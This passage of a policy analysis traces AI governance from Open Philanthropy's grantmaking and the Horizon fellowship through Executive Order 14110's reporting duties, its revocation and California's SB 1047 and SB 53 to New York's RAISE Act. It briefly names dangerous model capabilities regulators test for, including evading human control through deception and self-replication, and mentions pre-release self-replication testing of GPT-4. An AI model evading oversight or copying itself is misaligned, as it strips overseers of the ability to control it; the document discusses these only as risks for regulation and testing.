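*Frontier AI Regulation* came out two months after the grant, and its 24 authors almost certainly needed longer than that to write it. GovAI said that Open Philanthropy was its largest funder to date and that it wanted a wider range of supporters. Open Philanthropy says it gave GovAI another $2.5 million for general support in 2024.

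A grant's stated purpose can mislead, as the funding for IAPS shows. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* describes a grant for "staff salaries and other operational costs," which matches none of the ideas. Yet IAPS produced one of the main studies of location checks for chips, which is work on idea 2. Compute governance was one of the three subjects the think tank was known for, so Open Philanthropy could expect such work without asking for it. IAPS received a further two-year grant of $11.5 million in April 2025, again for general support, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*.

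A funder can therefore promote an idea by giving grants to a group that already favors it, so the lack of a match in the table is only weak evidence that the list had no influence.

CNAS's July 2022 grant was for "work related to artificial intelligence policy and governance," according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*. A later grant was 62 percent larger, at $8.3 million over three years, and Good Ventures described its purpose in the same words. The description therefore doesn't show whether the staff's wishes for CNAS had become more specific.

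### The list or the views behind it

Muehlhauser's role could support the view that the list steered money. He favored these ideas and recommended large gifts to RAND. Organizations working on compute and licensing received a good deal of money in the two years after he published the list. Alstott of RAND was circulating a licensing proposal in Congress within two days of the post.

The same facts fit another explanation: both the list and the grants may have come from views that Muehlhauser and the people around him already held. He had taken all twelve ideas from other people, some of whom worked for his grantees. In 2021 Open Philanthropy hired Rethink Priorities for $612,185 to do research on AI governance, with Muehlhauser as the staff member in charge. The research was partly meant to influence the funder. Open Philanthropy wrote that the results "may help inform our AI policy grantmaking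 strategy." Rethink Priorities later ran the survey of intermediate goals that Muehlhauser cited in the list.

General support for GovAI and RAND would have been unsurprising even if Muehlhauser had never published the post. He had funded GovAI for years, and Open Philanthropy had paid for most of CSET, Matheny's previous think tank. A sudden series of projects on antitrust or shutdown switches would have been stronger evidence that the post influenced the grants, because the foundation had no obvious history with either. On this evidence, the shared origin is the better explanation. Writing the list may have helped the staff choose between particular applications, but nothing public shows that it did.

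A critic of Open Philanthropy might reply that this hardly matters, because if Muehlhauser's opinions affected the grants, they did so whether or not he had listed them. That is fair, and it is why most of the public argument has been about the organizations he funded.

### The Horizon fellowship

The fellowship got the most attention because it put people inside government. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside $2.87 million for that year's fellows, who received training, mentoring and a full-time placement at an organization working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy says the money went to individual fellows and some of their host organizations. The consultants who ran the program then set up a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which took over the fellowship.

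By October 2023, Horizon fellows were working for Senator Blumenthal and for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main partners on AI legislation. Others had gone to the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. Politico also found an Open Philanthropy web page that described drafting legislation as part of a fellow's work.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. With Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, he said congressional fellows should not work on policy issues in which their funder has an interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was paying.

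Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the program was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not test applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the foundation had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. But Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect a particular worldview. People who already cared about these risks were presumably more likely to apply, so a fellowship could lean toward the funder's concerns even without screening.

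Levine would not say how much the foundation had spent on fellows after the initial grant, and Zwetsloot did not say what share of Horizon's budget it provided. According to Granted AI, a site that compiles tax filings, the Good Ventures Foundation gave Horizon $11.8 million in general support in 2023. That is about 98 percent of the foundation grants the site records for Horizon, though the site may not list every donor.

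The fellows' work varied. Young's office said its fellow dealt mainly with biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee later hired that fellow full-time. Blumenthal's fellow is the closest link to the list because of the senator's licensing framework, though his office would not discuss the fellow's part in it. Zwetsloot and several critics agreed that the situation arose partly because Congress has too few staff who understand technology. Offices with their own experts would have less need for experts supplied by outside groups.

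### Grantees' independence and paid disagreement

Other grantees also denied that money had influenced their work. RAND's spokesman cited strict rules against interference by funders. CSET said it had "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations, and CNAS said it took no institutional positions on policy. These denials may well be true, but they don't address all of the criticism, because a donor who picks researchers whose conclusions are fairly predictable doesn't need to interfere with their reports.

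Open Philanthropy answered that it also picked people it disagreed with. Levine told Politico that many of its AI policy grantees did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe. Berger and Oehlsen gave examples in 2025. One group the foundation had funded found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, while RAND, under somewhat different conditions, found that current models did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. The foundation also held an essay contest on AI risk and gave the top prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that strongly challenged its thinking.

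These are examples of paying for unwelcome evidence, but they concern how large the risks are. They don't show that the foundation also funded people who opposed licensing or chip tracking. The grantees whose views on licensing Politico described, Alstott and Matheny at RAND and Paul Scharre at CNAS, all favored it. But they aren't a fair sample, because a reporter looking for a network would naturally find its supporters first. Deborah Raji thought the whole group was "so homogenous in their ideology" that its opponents could not match its coordination.

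### Ideas without anyone to promote them

In 2025, an advocate whose group had drafted model AI legislation for Congress complained of almost the opposite problem. He counted at least three researchers for every advocate in AI governance and wanted funders to move money and jobs from research to advocacy. In his view, many good proposals were "orphaned" because nobody had written them up as bills or regulations and taken them to someone with the power to adopt them.

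His examples overlap with the list. As far as he knew, nobody had drafted a letter by which the Justice Department could waive antitrust enforcement for safety talks (idea 9), prepared a proposal to reserve more federal money for safety research after a $20 million allocation in 2023 (idea 7), or worked out the time and cost of building monitoring features into chips (idea 2). States also lacked ready-made language on strict liability (idea 11). He invited corrections, so this was an informed impression rather than a survey. But if the list had guided a large budget, more of its ideas would probably have had a sponsor after two years.

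His complaint is compatible with Politico's account, because a fellow in a Senate office can have access without having a bill to offer. Tax law is one reason for the imbalance. Most research money comes from donations to charities, which may spend only a limited amount on lobbying. He pointed out that the same law allows a charity to publish research supporting a particular policy if it presents the facts fully and fairly. A think tank could therefore recommend one plan, with a budget and a responsible agency, instead of discussing several.

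Muehlhauser's doubts from 2020 about policies that might do harm are the main argument against the advocate, and they still applied to the twelve ideas in 2023. The advocate believed that the status quo would probably end in catastrophe, which makes waiting for more research much riskier. Drafting a bill had also taught his group something that more academic research might never have revealed. Congressional staff kept asking which department would run the new office the bill proposed. The group asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that it did not want an enforcement role, and concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office.

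Open Philanthropy did fund some advocacy. It described its June 2023 grant to the Foundation for American Innovation as being for "policy research and advocacy," and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* lists advocacy among that organization's activities. Both organizations then received exit grants, final payments that give a grantee time to find other funders. The Center for AI Safety got $1.87 million in October 2023, enough for about a year, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. The Foundation for American Innovation got its last grant in July 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant*. The exit grants lend the complaint some support, but their descriptions give no reasons for ending the funding, so they don't show that Open Philanthropy had turned against advocacy.

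### The strategy of 2025

In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen gave the foundation's own account of its approach under three headings. "Visibility" meant knowing what advanced models can do and how they are likely to develop, through tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts, journalism, and research on how much access auditors need. "Safeguards" meant technical protections and rules that make the worst outcomes less likely. "Capacity" meant people and institutions, and covered fellowships, career advice, and conferences.

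Much of this resembles the list. The work on testing is close to idea 6, and the safeguards include safety research and information security, as in ideas 5, 7 and 8. Both documents mention preventing "unintended proliferation." The essay also praises the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for developing safety standards, the sort of cooperation idea 9 was meant to make easier. The essay does not itself call for licenses for models or clusters. It quotes Muehlhauser's doubts from 2020 but does not mention his twelve ideas.

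Berger and Oehlsen wrote that they were usually skeptical of regulation that would not reduce the worst risks, and that they often found proposals aimed at smaller harms too restrictive. They wanted the work to remain bipartisan. They noted that AI's growing economic importance had produced a "new and well-financed opposition" to many safety efforts, which gave the foundation a reason to take advocacy more seriously than it had in 2020.

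The foundation's leaders named two bills, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in Congress and SB 53 in California, as examples of valuable proposals to make large developers adopt safety and security practices. The bills appear in a list of policy work "some but not all of which we have funded," so the essay shows that the leaders liked them, but not that the foundation paid anyone to promote them.

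## October 2023: the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 created the first federal duties for developers of frontier models. President Joe Biden signed it on October 30, 2023, when the senators' licensing plan was still a one-page outline. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), runs 36 pages and covers subjects ranging from visas to civil rights. Section 4.2, about three pages long, is the part closest to Muehlhauser's list, but it required reports rather than the licenses he had proposed.

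### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed that it intended to. The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting these abilities.

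The company had to report on:

- its current and planned training, including how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and who held the model weights, and how it protected them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behavior, and what the company had done about the results

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance for these tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence "real or virtual events," and self-replication. ARC had tested GPT-4 for self-replication before its release.

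Section 4.2 required developers to report test results but did not require them to run any tests. A developer that had never tested its model for biological dangers could truthfully answer that it had no results. Officials might have found that answer alarming, but the order gave them no power to demand a test or delay the model. Similarly, a company had to tell the government how it protected its model weights but did not have to improve poor security.

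### The thresholds

A company may not know whether its model fits this definition until it has finished training, so the order also set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. Until Commerce set technical conditions for the reports, as the order required, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

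Under the earlier assumptions about renting A100 chips, 10^26 operations would cost about $330 million. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so reaching it would cost about $330,000. A well-funded university laboratory could afford that, so this part of the duty might have applied to academic scientists as well as companies like OpenAI.

A separate duty required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's existence, location and computing power, whether or not they trained any models themselves. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in a single data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second for AI training. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 of the newer chips from the earlier examples.

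A cluster at the 10^20 line needs 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, and about 29 days at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed. The line was high enough that a cluster a third as large, with about 33,000 chips, could train a model at the 10^26 threshold in 87 days at that 40 percent rate, and its owner wouldn't have had to report the cluster. To cover every cluster that could do this within 90 days, Commerce would have had to lower the line to about 3 × 10^19 operations per second.

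The company training the model would still have had to report the training run. That is enough if the company is honest, but idea 3 was meant to reveal hardware belonging to dishonest companies. The words "single datacenter" left another gap. On a literal reading, an owner with 60,000 chips at each of two linked sites did not have a reportable cluster, even though the combined total was more than enough for one.

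### Foreign customers of cloud companies

For cloud companies, the order only told the Commerce Department to propose regulations. One would make American providers report when a foreign customer used their computers to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of the providers' services would have to report such customers too, and providers would have to cut off resellers that refused. A second regulation would make providers ensure that foreign resellers verified their customers' identities and kept records of their names, addresses, means of payment and the IP addresses they logged in from.

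This is a know-your-customer rule, but it is narrower than the one the GovAI researchers had suggested that summer, which would have covered very large purchases of computing in general. The interim test for a foreign training run was harder to meet than the test for an American model. The model had to need more than 10^26 operations, and the customer had to train it on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. A foreign customer that rented the 33,000 chips from the last example for 87 days would have met only the first condition, so the provider would not have had to report the run.

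### The order and the list, idea by idea

| Idea | Closest provision in the order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Export controls on models | A study of models with public weights, and planned reports on foreign training runs | Absent |
| 2. Hardware security features | None | Absent |
| 3. Track chips and license clusters | Reports on large clusters, but no tracking of individual chips | Weakened |
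| 4. License frontier models | Reports on current and planned training | Weakened |
| 5. Security requirements | Reports on security measures | Weakened |
| 6. Tests and independent audits | Reports on the company's test results, and NIST guidance | Weakened |
| 7. Fund safety research | Energy Department tools for testing dangerous capabilities, if money was available | Weakened |
| 8. Fund security research | Pilot projects that used AI to find flaws in government software | Weakened |
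| 9. Antitrust safe harbor | None | Absent |
| 10. Incident reporting | No general duty, but a program to track AI errors that harm patients | Mostly absent |
| 11. Developers' liability | None | Absent |
| 12. Rapid shutdown | None | Absent |

The order adopted none of the twelve ideas in full. It adopted one purpose of ideas 3 and 4, which Muehlhauser called "visibility," since the government would learn about large clusters and training runs, but left out their other purpose, which was to control them. On antitrust, it leaned in the opposite direction from idea 9. Its general principles included "stopping unlawful collusion," and it offered no reassurance to rivals who wanted to cooperate on safety.

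A few provisions could have led to stricter rules later. The Secretary of Homeland Security had to recommend ways to regulate or oversee the training, release and use of models that might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Commerce had to consult the public about models with published weights and then send the president policy recommendations. Neither provision required the government to act on the recommendations.

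### Why licenses became reports

The explanation is probably mostly legal. The reporting duties rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the president to make sure that American industry can supply the national defense and to demand information from companies, including for studies of what American industry can do. The power to demand information is narrower than a power to forbid training, and specialists generally thought a full licensing system would need a new statute.

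Commerce argued in a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) that makers of military equipment, intelligence sensors and cybersecurity software were already using AI and would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore had to know who was developing the models, whether they were reliable, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Commerce also wanted the results of tests on biological weapons and self-replication, so that the government could prepare for enemies who might use such models to make weapons.

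The argument is strongest for questions a military buyer would ask, such as whether a model is reliable. It is weaker for questions about a commercial chatbot that no defense contractor plans to use. Still, the law Commerce was using does let it ask questions, and requiring a license would have taken a much bolder reading of that law.

The cloud rules rested on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In his report to Congress, *House Document 118-75*, Biden tied them to a continuing national emergency over malicious cyber activity. The rules covered foreign users and resellers of American cloud services, not American customers. But a provider can hardly tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so American customers might have noticed the rules anyway.

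Legal limits don't fully explain what the order left out. The government already controlled chip exports under existing law, and in January 2025 the Biden administration used export rules to restrict the weights of models above a compute threshold, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The government could presumably have started on idea 1 in 2023. It ordered a study of published weights instead, which suggests that officials were undecided about the policy, and the order mentions both "substantial benefits to innovation" and substantial security risks.

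### A survey and two proposed rules in 2024

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs the export controls, sent a compulsory survey on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that agencies had completed every task due within 90 days. Companies now had to share the information the order required, and Commerce had proposed a rule on foreign customers of cloud companies.

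In September 2024 BIS proposed to replace the one-time survey with quarterly reports. A company would have to say whether it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a cluster above the reporting threshold, or planning to do either in the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. BIS promised to keep the answers confidential.

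The proposal closed one of the gaps in the order by dropping the requirement that a cluster be in a single data center, so linked sites could count together. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. It also specified that owners should calculate a chip's speed "without sparsity." Sparsity is a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic and lets manufacturers advertise higher speeds. A separate survey would cover biological models.

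BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all of them large, were above the thresholds, and that the new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If there were 15, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Even at $200 an hour, the reports would cost each company about $67,000 a year, compared with the $4 million assumed earlier for a license.

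The reporting duties cost little, but information could reach BIS late. Suppose a company filed its notice on April 15 and decided a week later to train a model using 10^26 operations. If it started on May 1, on a cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second running at 40 percent of full speed, it would finish around May 30. Its next notice would be due on July 15, and BIS might not get detailed answers until the middle of August. By then the company could have been selling the model for two months. Under idea 4, it could not have started training without permission.

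Critics also questioned the thresholds. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to using computing power to decide who had to report. BIS wrote that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. Nearly a year after the order, the reporting duty for models therefore still applied mostly to future projects and covered few, if any, finished models.

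### Revocation on January 20, 2025

Donald Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended the presidential instruction behind the reports after less than 15 months. There is no known final version of the BIS reporting rule, so quarterly filing never became routine for companies.

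The revocation could not take back what companies had already told Commerce. It also left the statutes unchanged, so another president could order a similar survey as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force. The compute threshold remained in use elsewhere. Lawmakers in several states used 10^26 operations in bills on frontier models, and the January 2025 export rule applied the same kind of test to model weights.

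In June 2026, a new executive order revived some of Executive Order 14110's aims in a weaker form by setting up a voluntary framework. According to the text in the Federal Register, the framework would let developers give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

### RAND's part in the drafting

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND, which had received large grants from Open Philanthropy that year, played a key role in writing the order. According to the summary in a letter from Senator Ted Cruz, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, RAND staff, including its senior information scientist, gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Jason Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order.

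A RAND spokesperson answered that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some of the provisions. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), the spokesman Jeffrey Hiday described this as RAND's ordinary work of researching important subjects and sharing the results. The two accounts differ on how much RAND contributed, and neither shows how much of RAND's text remained after the White House's revisions. But RAND did not deny having helped, so it had some part in the order beyond publishing papers that officials read.

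Cruz, the senior Republican on the committee, wrote to Matheny on September 13, 2024. He asked RAND to explain its role in detail within two weeks and to name everyone who had worked on the order. He also listed RAND's connections to the industry. Matheny was on the five-person trust that oversees Anthropic, and a member of OpenAI's board until November 2023 also worked for RAND part-time. These connections raise fair questions about conflicts of interest. Cruz was less accurate when he called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies. It was a separate organization, though Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

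He also wrote that the order let officials monitor every company developing, or even considering, an AI model. The 10^26 threshold excluded nearly all of them. His larger fear was that the government would use AI safety to control speech. The closest item in section 4.2 covers tools that influence "real or virtual events." That wording is vague enough to make the worry understandable, but the item required companies to report only test results.

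### Did the order contain all six recommendations?

Cruz's most specific claim is that the order "captures all six" recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to Congress. Alstott had circulated the licensing proposal in April, and he testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, about six weeks before Biden signed the order (Alstott 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*).

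| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips: reports, adequate cybersecurity, and identity checks for very large computations | Reports on clusters of about 100,000 chips, with planned rules for foreign cloud customers | Partial |
| Required security for models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Reports on security, with the same threshold | Partial |
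| Independent assessment, with power to hold back unsafe models | Reports on the company's tests, with no power to hold back a model | Slight |
| A safe harbor for sharing safety and security problems | None | None |
| Identity checks on customers who buy synthetic genes or the machines that make them | A framework to encourage screening, which federally funded researchers' suppliers would have to follow | Partial |
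| Compulsory screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length | The same framework, with no set length | Partial |

Cruz's claim is therefore wrong as he stated it. The order dealt with five of the six subjects, but it weakened all five recommendations and omitted the safe harbor. It weakened the third recommendation the most. Alstott wanted assessments before, during and after training, and compared them to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, but section 4.2 did not require anyone to review a model before its release.

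The claim has some basis, though, because both documents include an unusual combination of subjects: large clusters, a threshold of 10^26 operations and the screening of synthetic genes. If RAND was giving the White House draft text at about the same time, as Politico reported, some shared wording and subjects would be expected. The comparison can't show which version came first, because Alstott may have been telling senators about ideas that the White House was already considering.

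### Other sources for the same provisions

The 10^26 threshold could have come from a source other than RAND. *Frontier AI Regulation*, written partly by people who worked at AI companies, had suggested it in July. The GovAI group's response to the White House that summer had recommended reports on large training runs before any license. In this respect, the response is closer to the final order than either Alstott's testimony or Muehlhauser's list.

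The tests match the companies' own promises even more closely. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and protect unreleased weights. The dangers they agreed to test for included cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication and help with weapons, the same four that section 4.2 lists. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House (2023) described the order as building on the work that had produced these voluntary commitments from 15 companies. A company that had kept its promise would already have had most of the test results that Commerce asked for.

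Other parts of the order had a longer history inside government. Its definitions for the cloud rules came from Executive Order 13984, which dealt with foreign hackers who rented American computers. Trump had signed that order on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office. The Biden administration was planning public testing by May 2023, when it announced that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others would take part in a public assessment of their models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Navigating the AI Landscape*.

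Some of these sources weren't independent of Open Philanthropy, whose grantees included GovAI, RAND and CSET. *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023) records that CSET's executive director testified beside Alstott in September. The third witness came from another Washington think tank. Matheny (2023) had warned the Senate about AI-designed biological weapons on March 8, almost six weeks before Muehlhauser published anything on his twelve ideas.

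The 2026 Washington Examiner report on Benjamin Buchanan's move from CSET to the White House is weaker evidence about the order, because its main example is the chip controls and it doesn't show who wrote section 4.2. Matheny, who had brought Buchanan in, had left the White House more than a year before Biden signed the order. Buchanan pointed out that Trump had used the same staff exchange program to hire AI experts.

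The case that RAND influenced the order is therefore much stronger than the case that Muehlhauser's list did. No public evidence shows that the White House used his post, and the order lacks the provisions that might have pointed to it, such as emergency shutdown switches or an antitrust safe harbor. The order also supported two measures he had deliberately left out. It told agencies to make it easier for foreign AI experts to get visas, which he thought might or might not help. It also supported a national AI research cloud, which he had guessed would be unhelpful, and the government opened a pilot version in January 2024.

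## 2024 to 2026: state laws from California's SB 1047 onward

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report test results but gave nobody the power to block the release of a dangerous model. While the order was still in force, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, which would have made releasing such a model unlawful. The bill used the order's thresholds for large models and clusters but imposed much heavier duties. The Assembly passed it 48–16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate gave final approval 30–9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

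### Which models SB 1047 covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have set the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

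The bill covered a model only if it passed both the compute test and the dollar test. On the assumptions used earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $330 million in 2023, so at first the dollar test excluded no model that passed the compute test. But any threshold fixed in dollars has the drawback that it covers less as prices fall. If prices halved every two years, the same training run would cost less than $100 million after about three and a half years, and the bill would no longer cover it.

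### Its duties, matched to the list

| Idea | What SB 1047 required |
|---|---|
| 3. Track chips and license clusters | Cluster operators had to check large customers, but needed no license and did not have to track chips |
| 4. License frontier models | No license, but a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" |
| 5. Security requirements | Reasonable cyber and physical protection before training began, including against sophisticated attackers |
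| 6. Tests and independent audits | A written safety plan with a testing procedure, and an annual outside audit from 2026 |
| 10. Incident reporting | A report to the state Attorney General within 72 hours |
| 11. Developers' liability | Lawsuits by the Attorney General for penalties and damages |
| 12. Rapid shutdown | The ability to stop training and every copy under the developer's control |

The bill therefore covered seven of the twelve ideas at least in part. It had nothing on export controls, hardware features, research funding for safety or security, or antitrust. It also included plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, similar to a national project that Muehlhauser had deliberately left off his list.

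"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted too.

The ban on release was the closest the bill came to idea 4. Before release, the developer had to assess whether its model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer itself decided whether to release the model, and had 30 days after release to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer. If the Attorney General disagreed, they could sue but could not refuse a license.

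Idea 12 left open who would declare an emergency that required a shutdown. The bill gave that decision to the developer, under conditions the developer had written into its own safety plan. The developer had to consider whether a sudden shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that relied on the model. The shutdown duty didn't cover copies outside the developer's control, so it did not by itself forbid publishing the weights.

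SB 1047 also required cluster operators to be able to cut off a customer's training run. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and IP addresses, keep those records for seven years, and assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. The bill applied to all customers, while the federal proposals under the executive order dealt only with foreign ones.

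The bill kept the order's threshold for a large cluster, 10^20 operations a second, but dropped its requirement that all the machines be in one data center. A cluster a third as large could still train a covered model, and its operator would have none of these duties.

SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek penalties for violations that caused injury, property damage or theft, or that imminently threatened public safety. The penalty could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* calls these provisions "strict liability," but the final text is closer to a negligence rule. Courts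 would have had to consider whether the developer had taken reasonable care, partly by comparing its safety plan with those of its competitors. Victims would still have had to sue under existing law.

### The arguments and the veto

Supporters of the bill included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI. The leading companies had already promised the White House to test for many of the same dangers, so supporters could describe the bill as a way to enforce those promises. Anthropic asked for changes. After the legislature made some of them, the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain.

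OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California. Other opponents worried about its effect on published model weights. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care over copies that other people had modified, unless those people had used enough computing power to count as developers themselves. A company can't supervise everyone who downloads its weights, so a cautious lawyer might have advised it not to publish them. The bill excluded harm to which the model had not materially contributed, but companies would not have known how much protection that gave them until a court ruled on it.

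In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He thought smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting. Fisher Phillips attributes the veto to fears for the competitiveness of California's AI industry.

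Newsom's objection about size has some merit. The executive order had set a threshold a thousand times lower for biological models because of the same concern. But the objection can't have been decisive for him, because a year later he signed a law that uses the same 10^26 threshold and puts most of its duties on a smaller group of companies.

### SB 53: companies must keep their own promises

That law was SB 53, also by Wiener. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. He presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

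California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

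A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, decides whether to release a model, uses outside evaluators and secures unreleased weights. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

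A company therefore only has to write about the subjects of ideas 5 and 6. It can describe modest security or a small role for outside evaluators and still comply with the law if the description is true. If it later finds a promise inconvenient, it can change the framework and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. But a company can be fined for breaking a promise that is still in its framework, whereas companies could not be fined for breaking the promises they made to the White House in 2023.

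The revenue test also leaves a gap, because a model's danger doesn't depend on how much its developer sold last year. A start-up with no sales could raise $2 billion and spend half of it on one training run. SB 1047 would have covered the start-up because of that spending. Under SB 53, it must report serious incidents and publish a few basic facts about its model, such as the release date and intended uses, but it needs no safety framework. The law's fines for failing to report apply only to large developers. These lighter rules spare the challengers that critics of licensing worried about in 2023.

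### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing any model they determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that she signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

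The changes followed pressure from the technology industry, as Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. They cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced a compute test for large developers with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, does not ban release. Its scope is the same as SB 53's apart from a few extra qualifiers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). One qualifier exempts academic research at New York's accredited colleges and universities.

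New York added a requirement that resembles idea 4. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement names the developer's main owners and contacts, and the developer pays a share of the office's costs. This is registration rather than a license, since the statement does not cover whether the model is safe.

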